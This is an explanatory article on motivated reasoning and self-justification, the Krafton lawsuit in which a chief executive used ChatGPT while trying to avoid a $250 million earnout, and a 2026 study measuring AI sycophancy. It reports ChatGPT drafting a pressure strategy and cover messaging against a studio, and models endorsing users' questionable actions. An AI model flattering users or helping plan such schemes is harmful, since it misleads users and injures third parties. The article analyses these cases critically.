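# Language Models and the Justification of Ethically Questionable Personal Decisions

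## How people justify what they already want to do

Self-justification is finding reasons that make one's own conduct acceptable to oneself or to others. Psychologists have studied it at least since 1957, when Leon Festinger published a theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs clash and often relieve it by adjusting their beliefs. People can also justify an act before they commit it. Someone who wants to read a partner's messages, or to leave some cash income off a tax return, usually has a prior lean (an inclination that existed before anyone else heard of the plan) and looks for reasons to act on it.

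People used to look for such justifications on their own or with a friend they expected to be sympathetic. Many now use an AI assistant, a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini built on a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate more text. An assistant replies immediately at any hour, can write fluently in the vocabulary of law or ethics, and normally has only the user's account to go on. Whether it takes the user's side, whether it supplies arguments the user did not already have, and whether the user then acts differently are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An assistant can flatter someone who had already decided, or offer a good argument that the user ignores.

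### Motivated reasoning and its limit

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants influences how they search for and weigh evidence. By the 1970s, critics argued that every experiment cited as evidence of this could be explained equally well by people's prior expectations. For example, a student who credits good marks to talent and blames bad ones on the exam may be protecting their ego. But the student may also simply expect to do well, in which case bad luck is the more likely explanation for a failure.

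Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that wishes affect reasoning through ordinary mental processes. People who want a particular conclusion search memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combine what they find into new beliefs. For example, people who want to think that they will succeed academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and may also work out a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They do not notice that they also know things that support the opposite conclusion, or that they might have argued for it if they had wanted it to be true. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

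This is more than wishful thinking because people can't conclude whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that, in Kunda's words, "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find support for it. Otherwise they often have to accept the conclusion they hoped to avoid.

Kunda was writing about people reasoning without help, so applying her theory to language models is an inference, not one of her findings. If the difficulty of building a passable case is what restrains people, then anything that makes one easier to build weakens that restraint. An assistant can list, in seconds, a dozen considerations that the person would never have remembered, and order them better than the person would have. It can also seem much like the dispassionate observer the person was trying to satisfy.

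The inference could fail, though. For small wrongs, people may already have all the justification they need ("everyone does it"), and a better one would add nothing. An assistant also makes the opposing case just as easy to produce, and Kunda notes that strong arguments for an unwelcome position do move people. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the person asks for and how the assistant responds.

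Not everyone who asks an assistant has already reached a conclusion. Kunda distinguishes wanting a particular answer from wanting a correct one, and reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and made fewer common reasoning errors. The expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. People who were told afterwards did no better, even though they had not yet given their judgment. Someone who turns to an assistant after a week of assembling excuses may be in a similar position to those who were told afterwards.

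In a classic 1992 study, Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed how people's wishes affect the way they handle evidence. They told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that it meant they did not. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result than people hoping not to see it. In a companion experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of information, most of it damning, and could stop whenever they felt sure. Participants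 who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going.

The longer wait at the strip is defensible, because most people have no dangerous deficiency and it is sensible to check a surprising result. That defence works less well for the cards, where the evidence was the same and only participants' liking for the person differed. Ditto and Lopez add to Kunda's account the idea that people stop searching when they find what they want and continue when they don't. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says people ask "can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "must I?" of an unwelcome one. Continuing the search takes almost no effort in a conversation with an assistant. A user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question, add a mitigating detail or start a fresh chat, and stop at the first reply that approves.

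A more recent result complicates the "illusion" part of Kunda's account. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports that people whose bias serves a moral end often know about it and think it justified. This applies to someone who refuses out of loyalty to believe ill of a friend, but it may not apply to someone who wants to keep another person's money. The boundary is not firm, though, because many people who want the money can describe keeping it as a duty to their family.

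Rationalization is narrower than motivated reasoning. It means constructing reasons for an act or wish that had other causes. A motivated reasoner may still be undecided, while someone who is rationalizing already has a conclusion and needs to justify it.

### Excuses before and after the act

It takes little to make a lie feel acceptable, as an experiment published in 2011 by the psychologist Shaul Shalvi and colleagues shows. Participants rolled a die under a cup, out of others' sight, and earned more money for reporting a higher number. They could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but were meant to report only the first roll. No one could catch an individual liar, but lying could be detected across the group. Honest reports of a single roll average 3.5 and include a six about 17 per cent of the time, while the highest of three rolls averages almost 5 and is a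 six about 42 per cent of the time. The reports resembled the highest of three rolls. Participants lied less when they could see only one roll.

The extra rolls did not change the rules or the chance of detection, but they gave participants a true statement, "I did roll a five", that was close to the false one. Participants apparently found it easier to report a number they had seen than one they had made up, and Shalvi and colleagues also found that people judged such a lie less unethical.

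Self-serving justifications are reasons that let a person profit from a wrong and still feel moral. In a 2015 review, Shalvi and three co-authors sorted them by whether people find them before or after the act. Before the act, people exploit ambiguity, as when a consultant charges a family dinner to the firm because the policy never defines a "working meal". Or they point to someone else who benefits, as when an employee pads a claim and shares the proceeds with a colleague. After the act, people may apologize or perform a cleansing ritual, confess to part of what they did (the teenager who admits to one beer), or distance themselves from it by judging other people's lapses severely.

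In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) suggest that people can also welcome advice to break a rule as a justification, even when it comes from a machine. In their die-roll experiment, dishonest advice from an AI model increased dishonesty.

Sometimes people do not need a reason to do what they want, because not knowing how it affects others is enough. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a simplified dictator game, in which one participant decides how much money they and a stranger will receive. In the basic version, the decider could choose option A, worth $6 to them and $1 to the stranger, or option B, worth $5 to each. Only 26 per cent chose A. In another version, deciders knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, which would make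 A better for both. Deciders could click a button to find out which, free of charge.

Anyone who cared about the stranger should have clicked the button to reveal the payoffs, but many did not. Among deciders whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, 63 per cent took the selfish option. Leaving the payoffs hidden gave people moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty or indirectness that lets them act selfishly without seeming selfish to others or to themselves. Similarly, someone selling a used car might hear a noise in the gearbox and avoid having a mechanic look at it.

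Each of those two percentages comes from a group of fewer than twenty deciders, but the result has held up better than most from samples that small. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original, by running the experiment double-blind and controlling for other explanations. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* describes the original as arguably the most influential paper on strategic ignorance in experimental economics. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who behave fairly when the consequences of their choices are clear do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves. If they are right, quite a lot of fair behaviour depends on people lacking an excuse to act selfishly.

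Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, studied how ordinary people come to take part in cruelty without feeling that they have betrayed their standards. He concluded that they temporarily stop applying those standards, a process he named moral disengagement, and he listed eight mechanisms for it. These mechanisms work just as well for small wrongs, such as padding an expense claim.

| Mechanism | What the person does | What an employee padding an expense claim might think |
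|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a good end | "It goes on my children's school trip." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a milder name | "I rounded up." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "The directors fly first class." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the decision on an authority | "My manager said to claim whatever the system accepts." |
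| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the decision over a group | "The whole team does it." |
| Distortion of consequences | Plays down the harm | "They'll never miss forty dollars." |
| Dehumanization | Denies that there is a person on the other side | "It's a corporation." |
| Attribution of blame | Makes the victim the cause | "They should have given me the raise." |

Much of the evidence for this list comes from questionnaires, in which people who accept such statements also tend to misbehave more. That correlation fits Bandura's theory, but it could also arise because people who misbehave adopt the excuses afterwards. The list is still useful as a catalogue. Every entry in its last column is a sentence, and assistants are good at producing plausible sentences on request.

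### Moral licensing, a separate idea with a poor record

The 2015 review by Shalvi and co-authors also counts moral licensing among the justifications that people find before an act. In moral licensing, people feel freer to behave badly because they did something good earlier or have proof of good character. It is better treated separately, because neither reason bears on the act itself. For example, a man who volunteered all weekend may feel he has earned the right to inflate his mileage claim, even though volunteering does nothing to justify the false claim.

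*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the founding experiments. In the first, 200 Princeton students filled in a short survey. One group judged five sexist statements about "most women" (for instance, that most women are not really smart), another judged the same statements about "some women", and a third saw no statements. Claims about most women are easier to reject, and students rejected 4.15 of the five on average, against 2.49 in the "some" group. All the students then imagined managing a cement company and rated whether a job negotiating with building contractors suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had just rejected the statements about most women averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men in the "some" group and 4.6 for men who had seen no statements.

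Monin and Miller thought the men felt licensed to say that the job was better for a man because they had already shown that they were not sexist. They also tested whether merely reading blatantly sexist statements makes people speak more freely. They had 39 further men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without agreeing or disagreeing, and the effect disappeared. The women showed no effect, which nobody had predicted, and Monin and Miller could only suggest afterwards that the statements had annoyed them.

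A large literature grew from this, including studies of people who had bought green products or imagined giving to charity. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31, meaning that the average person in the licensed group behaved worse than the average person in the control group by about a third of a standard deviation. In that review, published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that null results were less likely to be published. In 2019, statistical corrections for that bias reduced the estimate to 0.18 by one method and to −0.05, effectively zero, by another.

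Direct replications have gone even worse. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment with 932 Americans online. Participants in this experiment first get the chance to hire a woman or a Black applicant. The effect was close to zero in the ethnicity scenario (d between 0.02 and 0.08) and reversed in the gender scenario (d between −0.38 and −0.50), where people with credentials showed less apparent prejudice. An earlier multi-laboratory project had reproduced the effect, but at a smaller size than the original.

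To test the literature as a whole, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of the studies that could be run online. They recruited two and a half times the original number of participants and preregistered their analyses. Of the 25 findings they compared, 73 per cent showed licensing in the original papers. In the repetitions, 8 per cent did, 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, moral consistency, where one good act makes the next more likely. The 8 per cent is two findings, one of them only marginally significant. In the clearer one, people reported their income less honestly after earning it from a platform with a social purpose.

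Donnelly and colleagues also found that researchers had applied the idea of licensing very broadly. One manipulation labeled as licensing gave people an excuse to buy a treat, which has nothing to do with past virtue and is a justification of the kind Shalvi studied.

Moral licensing may still occur when other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. They found a fairly large effect (g = 0.65, on much the same scale as d) when others could see what participants did, and a small one (0.13) when they could not. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 for observed behaviour and disappeared for unobserved behaviour. One interpretation is that licensing depends on reputation, because a lapse does less damage once other people think well of you. This would explain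 why online experiments keep failing to find the effect, but it is hard to reconcile with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which credentials worked although the audience did not know of them. The figure for observed behaviour is based on only 11 effects and 546 people, so it may not replicate in a large preregistered test either.

No published experiment seems to test licensing with AI assistants directly, for example by having an assistant praise a user's character and then measuring whether the user cheats. The outcome is hard to predict from existing results. There may be no effect when a user is alone, because nobody is watching, but some users may feel observed by the assistant. Praise could also make people more honest if they try to act consistently with it. One reason to run the experiment is that *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues,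 2012) found that people who expect to do something dubious first look for moral credentials, and an assistant that compliments its users would be a convenient source. Until somebody tests this, there is very little evidence that assistants corrupt people by licensing them, and the argument about justifications does not depend on that claim.

### Fabricated data

Evidence of fabricated data has been a worse problem for research on dishonesty than small samples. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper which had reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. Three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada had published evidence that somebody fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments, a field study with a car insurer. One of the three, Leif Nelson, is also a co-author of the licensing audit by Donnelly and colleagues. Two of the retracted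 paper's five authors, Dan Ariely and Francesca Gino, were among the best-known people in the field. In 2023, after an investigation at Harvard, journals retracted three more papers that Gino had co-written. Ariely and Gino both deny having fabricated data.

The results on motivated reasoning, the test strip, the three die rolls, wiggle room and moral credentials do not depend on any of those papers, and neither Ariely nor Gino was an author on the experiments. But Gino co-wrote the 2015 review of self-serving justifications with three others, so it is safer to use its terms than to count it as evidence.

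In a famous 2008 study related to the retracted work, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a problem-solving task than people who had recalled ten books. According to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, the people who tried to recall the commandments had claimed to solve 1.45 fewer problems. When a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment, the reminder did not reduce cheating. This gives reason to doubt that an assistant could keep its users honest by adding a line about integrity to its replies. It also fits Leib and colleagues' finding that advice promoting honesty did not make people more honest.

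### The overpayment

Suppose a client accidentally pays a freelance designer's $1,200 invoice twice and doesn't notice. The designer would like to keep the second payment and has more or less decided to, but feels uneasy and asks an assistant whether it is really necessary to tell the client. In most legal systems the client could demand the money back, but in practice nothing will happen unless one of them speaks up.

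The assistant might approve, replying that the designer has clearly worked hard for this client and that staying quiet is understandable. If the facts do not support this reply, it is an instance of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. The approval gives the designer no new reason to keep the money. On Kunda's account, it could still help the designer justify keeping it, because the designer has been trying to imagine what a neutral party would accept, and the assistant resembles a neutral party.

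Or the assistant might argue that the client has paid late three times, that keeping track of payments is the job of the client's accounts department, and that the designer did several rounds of unpaid revisions, which would come to about that much at the usual rate. Some of these arguments come straight from Bandura's list. The one about revisions has some merit, which probably makes it the most useful to somebody who wants to keep the money. An assistant can produce all of them without approving of keeping the money, for instance because the designer asked for the case on both sides. It can also reply to each argument, for example by saying that unpaid revisions are something to raise openly with the client.

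Finally, the model might help with wording and plans. It could draft a friendly note that thanks the client "for settling the account" without mentioning amounts, or suggest waiting until the client's books for the year have closed. This kind of help is for a designer who already has enough reasons and is stuck on what to write, so it doesn't require any change in what the designer believes.

In practice, these can occur separately. An assistant can tell the designer that keeping the money is wrong and then draft the note anyway, or approve warmly and add nothing useful. Even a reply with all three would not show that the assistant had changed the outcome, because the designer was already leaning toward keeping the money. Testing that would require comparing many designers with the same unexpected $1,200, including some who got a different answer or never asked.

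## The Krafton case: a chief executive, ChatGPT and a 250 million dollar payment

Conversations like the designer's rarely become public, but a lawsuit over a video game revealed part of one. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) describes how Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, consulted ChatGPT while looking for a way to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest corporate disputes in the United States, wrote the opinion, dated 16 March 2026, after a three-day trial. Much of it relies on internal messages in which Kim and his colleagues discussed what they wanted and why.

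### The purchase and the forecast

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised the sellers an earnout, a later payment that depends on revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million in the studio's best four consecutive quarters, up to $250 million. The payment would reach that limit at about $150 million in revenue. Only revenue up to the end of 2025 counted, though the sellers could extend the period by six months.

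A buyer in this position can save money by delaying releases until the period runs out. The contract therefore left control of the studio, including the timing of launches, with founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and with Ted Gill, who ran the business side. They would keep control as long as any one of the three worked there, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

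By May 2025 the studio was preparing an August release of *Subnautica 2* in "early access", in which players buy an unfinished game and comment on it. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful launch would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton put the studio's value to the company at only about $93.5 million.

Kim had led the purchase and thought that Krafton had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout as well would make him look like a "pushover", and wrote that being one would be a breach of duty for a company director. He also complained about the sellers' greed. Both arguments fit Bandura's list of mechanisms, since Kim presented not paying as a duty and blamed the people who would lose the money. The opinion contains no evidence that he got either argument from a chatbot.

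At a review meeting in late May, several Krafton executives argued that the game was not ready because it lacked "freshness" and "volume". Krafton's creative director thought it would be better to release the game that year, as the studio wanted. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, wrote to a colleague that he was beginning to suspect that people were inventing "excuses" not to pay the earnout.

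### From a warning to a plan

Kim began considering dismissing the three leaders. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that even a dismissal for cause would probably leave the earnout in place, while exposing the company to a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, and complained to Park that it was "now" starting to describe the earnout as difficult to cancel. If so, he said, this was "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". The answer was accurate, because the earnout did not depend on the three leaders staying. If one of them resigned, the contract only reduced the revenue counted toward the earnout by $1 million.

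Kim asked Park to contact the legal department and call him. Moments later she sent him the clause that gave the leaders control of the studio for as long as any of them worked there. She may only have meant to show him how well the contract protected them. But the clause also implied that if Krafton could validly dismiss all three leaders, it could decide the release date itself.

According to Will, Kim formed an internal task force at ChatGPT's suggestion. The task force, called Project X, was to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month.

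### What the strategy contained and what Krafton did

As part of the strategy, ChatGPT advised Krafton to keep repeating publicly that its highest priority was quality and the trust of fans, and to undermine the picture of a large corporation fighting an independent studio. On 12 June Krafton posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, without the studio's involvement. In it, Krafton announced that it had asked Cleveland and McGuire to lead the series again and falsely claimed that they were considering the invitation. Kim had suggested having ChatGPT draft the message. His stated aims were to win public support from fans and "legal validation of our legitimacy".

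ChatGPT's language about quality and trust is the part of the strategy that most resembles a justification, but it was meant for the public. The reasons Kim gave colleagues in private were that the deal was bad and that the sellers had taken advantage of him. There is no evidence in the record that ChatGPT's language changed how he saw the matter himself.

Other recommendations were pressure tactics. ChatGPT advised Krafton to "lock down" the rights to publish the game on consoles and on Steam, the largest online store for the studio's PC games, along with access to the game's code. It also proposed freezing the earnout while leaving room to negotiate. Krafton took control of the Steam account, which left the studio no practical way to launch. Gill repeatedly asked for the account back without success, and the lockout forced him to negotiate. None of these tactics required an argument that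 the sellers deserved less money, and in that respect they resemble the friendly note that an assistant might draft for the designer.

Finally, ChatGPT recommended preparing a legal defence by writing memos on the contract, logging all communications and consulting outside advisers. On 10 June, Krafton's legal department sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old titles and lead development of the sequel. Krafton also began collecting Cleveland's social media posts and evidence of his film work.

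The strategy also included retention packages for important staff and a mixture of hard and soft approaches to divide the studio. Will does not match either to particular actions. Gill and Krafton discussed a settlement in which the three leaders would leave for part of the earnout. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June, "It might actually be easier to just do a takeover." Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent dismissal letters to all three leaders.

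### Changing the reason afterwards

In the letters, Krafton gave only one reason, that the three intended to release *Subnautica 2* prematurely. Fortis Advisors, a firm representing the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July, and Krafton repeated that reason in its formal answer on 4 August. By September its lawyers were arguing instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly abandoned their jobs while Gill covered for them, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of confidential data. One of the lawyers told the court that the game's readiness had "nothing to do with termination or operational control".

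Much of what the new grounds alleged was true. Cleveland was working about four hours a week, on a film adaptation, and McGuire had moved to research on the social effects of games. The two founders had together downloaded more than 170,000 files, which Will called wrong. But to count under the contract, their conduct had to be intentionally dishonest, and Will held that this meant an aim to deceive.

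Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles. Gill told Park in early 2024 that Cleveland would not work directly on the sequel. Krafton's finance staff processed the founders' pay cuts, from nearly $400,000 to $100,000, and its chairman suggested giving Cleveland's film project official recognition. Delaware's "mend the hold" rule stops a party from giving one reason for breaking off a contract and then switching during the lawsuit to another that it knew about all along. Will found that the rule barred Krafton from citing the reduced roles, and that this ground would have failed anyway because the founders had been open about them.

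Krafton discovered the downloads only after the dismissals. An employer may sometimes rely on misconduct that it discovers later, but it must prove that it would have dismissed the person for that alone. Krafton's witnesses insisted that they would have done so, but Will did not believe them, given the messages about the earnout. Will also accepted that the three had copied the files to protect the studio's work from a takeover. The three had kept the files confidential and returned them.

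Will therefore called the later grounds pretextual, meaning that Krafton used them to hide its real reason, which was to avoid the payment. The opinion also suggests that the original ground was a pretext, because Krafton's own publishing team had supported the release.

The court's method helps to recognise rationalization, which is hard to detect from the quality of an argument. Will asked what Krafton knew and wanted when it made the decision. A reason the company discovered in July cannot explain a decision it made in June, however good the reason is. In the die-roll experiments, people found it easier to misreport a number they had really seen. Krafton's lawyers also worked from facts, but their claim that those facts had led to the dismissals was false.

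### How much did the chatbot matter?

In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger emphasise how much the chats revealed about Krafton's motives. They also warn that such conversations may not have the legal protection of a talk with a lawyer. The chats are much weaker evidence that ChatGPT influenced what Kim did.

Kim's inclination before the exchange of 2 June is well documented. He was already complaining about the deal and asking whether the release needed to be rushed, and Oliveira already suspected colleagues of making excuses. The case therefore does not show an assistant giving an idea to someone with no prior inclination towards it. It could still be an example of motivated reasoning aided by an assistant, in which someone who wants a particular conclusion gets two discouraging answers and keeps looking.

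People at Krafton also produced much of the material. On 4 June Yoon circulated a draft announcement to fans suggesting that the founders had not been involved with the game. Will does not date the "No-Deal" document, so the public framing may have begun with either Yoon or ChatGPT. Park had already described Cleveland as "negligent", an early version of what became Krafton's first replacement ground, although she did not accuse the studio of deceiving its parent company. Yoon proposed going ahead with the takeover. Locking an opponent out of a shared account and collecting documents are fairly obvious moves in a business dispute, and Krafton might well have made them without advice. ChatGPT's contribution is clearest in the creation of the task force, which Will attributes directly to its suggestion.

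The most important part of the conversation is missing. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat in which it answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. Between that answer and the strategy document, Kim may have pressed until the chatbot changed its answer, as assistants sometimes do. Or he may have stopped asking about cancelling the earnout and asked how to prepare for a failed negotiation, a question any business adviser would answer. His remark that ChatGPT "now" starts to call cancellation difficult hints at earlier, more encouraging replies, though it may only be loose phrasing.

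Any judgment of ChatGPT's conduct depends on what Kim told it. If he said that he wanted to avoid a debt and ChatGPT devised a cover story, it knowingly helped him do wrong. If he described a dispute with a subsidiary over an unfinished game, his request was in a grey area, because it was not plainly forbidden but might help him wrong someone. ChatGPT would then have had little means of knowing more. The surviving text fits either version. Some of it, such as the suggestion to log communications and seek outside advice, is ordinary prudence.

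News reports have gone beyond the court record. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, writes that Kim "pushed further" after the first answer and bypassed his legal team. The opinion describes no such pushing, and Kim had brought in the legal department by the end of May. Gioino also attributes to Will the remark that executives should exercise independent human judgment and not hand good-faith decisions to an AI, but the opinion contains no such passage. Will ruled on a breach of contract, and Krafton would have been just as liable if Kim had got the plan from a consultant.

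It is also a single corporate case. Kim was spending a company's money and could describe his interest as a duty to its shareholders. He had lawyers, a strategy department and at least one colleague willing to tell him that the plan was risky. The freelance designer with the extra $1,200 has none of these, so an assistant's answer might influence the designer more. The designer also has less to gain and no staff to carry out a plan. We can't tell from one executive's behaviour which of these differences matters most.

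### The remedy and the settlement

Will reinstated Gill as the studio's chief executive, with control over the release, and ordered Krafton to give back access to Steam. She did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract promised. Will also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026, and the sellers could extend it by another six months. The court left the question of whether Krafton must pay the earnout, and any damages, for a second phase of the case.

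*Subnautica 2* went on sale on 14 May 2026 and sold about 4 million copies, which reportedly triggered the full payment (The Express Tribune, *Subnautica 2 success triggers $250m earnout payment for Krafton amid legal dispute*, 2026). The two sides then settled. The sellers' side filed to withdraw the suit on 30 June, and Krafton confirmed this the next day without disclosing the amount (Inven Global, *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds*).

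Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to the studio's entire staff, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026), and Gill told Bloomberg that he was stepping down. The Next Web's full headline confuses the two chief executives, Gill, who left, and Kim, who used ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out* adds, citing the same interview, that Krafton will pay the bonuses in three annual instalments.

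Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether Krafton set out to deprive the sellers of their earnout in breach of the contract. Dhanawade and colleagues had thought the deleted logs might feature prominently in the second phase, which will no longer take place.

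## The 2026 Science study of assistants that take the user's side

Kim's logs were deleted, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT readily took his side. Even with the logs, one conversation could not show how often assistants do this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants took the user's side across thousands of prompts, then tested how agreeable replies affect people. The team, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, published the study in *Science* in March 2026.

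Earlier research had mostly tested whether models agree with false factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but affirms their actions.

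### Eleven models and three sets of prompts

The test covered four proprietary models: GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. An October 2025 preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), lists the exact model versions and places the tests between March and August 2025.

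The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 questions asking for personal advice, each with an answer written by a human. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post blamed the poster. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

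The third set had 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as falsely claiming to have sent documents that then came back in the mail. The researchers extracted them from another Reddit forum, r/Advice, and had GPT-4o sort them into 20 kinds of harm. Harm to relationships was the largest category, with 1,146 statements. Deception had 482, illegal acts 317 and misconduct at work 144.

These are single sentences without their context, and not all of them ask for approval. The *Science* article's example of illegality is someone who "could just superimpose" a former supervisor's signature on some work, which sounds like a plan. In the preprint's fuller version, the writer "stupidly thought" of doing so, which sounds more like a confession, and replying kindly to a confession is different from encouraging someone to forge a signature.

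### How to read the endorsement rate

The main measure is the action endorsement rate. A second model, GPT-4o, read each reply and labelled it as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving, approving only by implication, or neutral. The rate uses only the first two labels:

$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{approving replies}}{\text{approving replies} + \text{disapproving replies}}$$

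For example, GPT-5 explicitly approved of 284 of the problematic actions and disapproved of 218, so its rate is 284 / (284 + 218), or 57 per cent. Another 5,919 of its replies did neither, and its approvals make up only 4 per cent of all replies. The rate doesn't measure how often a user will hear approval, because it leaves out replies that don't take a side.

The researchers had a good reason to drop the unclear replies. Two human annotators agreed on 84 per cent of cases when choosing between approval and disapproval, but on only 49 per cent when they had to use all four labels. But dropping the unclear replies leaves out between 57 and 92 per cent of each model's replies to the advice questions and statements. The preprint also counts explicit approvals as a share of all replies to the advice questions, and on that measure nine of the 11 models still approved more often than humans.

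The problem did not arise with the Reddit posts, because the researchers told the models to give only a verdict. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of these posts, or 56 per cent when they could answer at length. Their average endorsement rate for the problematic statements was 47 per cent. The preprint gives the following rates for each model.

| Who replied | Advice questions | Problematic statements |
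|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 22% |
| Humans | 39% | not measured |

Results varied widely around the averages. On the Reddit posts, rates ranged from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Qwen was the most lenient model about Reddit conflicts but the strictest about problematic statements, so a model's degree of sycophancy can vary with the type of prompt.

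### Forty-nine per cent or 49 percentage points?

The most quoted result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for instance, reports that a model is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's point of view. On the advice questions, however, humans approved in 39 per cent of cases and the models in about 87 per cent on average. A rate 49 per cent higher than the human one would be only about 58 per cent.

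The models endorsed users' actions about 49 percentage points more often than humans did. On the advice questions, they did so more than twice as often, at 87% compared with 39%, a gap of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the rates were 51% and zero, a gap of 51 points. Stanford University (2026) describes the 49 as an average over these two sets, which is consistent with these gaps.

The Reddit half of that average is weaker evidence than it looks. The human rate there is zero because the study included only posts in which the top comment blamed the writer. A model that answered at random would find half of these writers not at fault and appear 50 percentage points more lenient than humans. Distinguishing siding with the user from poor judgment requires testing how a model treats the other party to the conflict, which the *Science* study did not do.

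The advice questions are better evidence, and the preprint's counts show that the gap comes mostly from a lack of criticism in the model's replies. Of roughly 3,000 replies each, GPT-4o explicitly approved in 577 and humans in 369. The difference in disapproval was much larger, with humans disapproving in 574 replies and GPT-4o in only 55. This matters for someone already leaning toward a decision, for whom hearing no objection may be enough. Similarly, the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval when they tested them.

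### Three experiments with people

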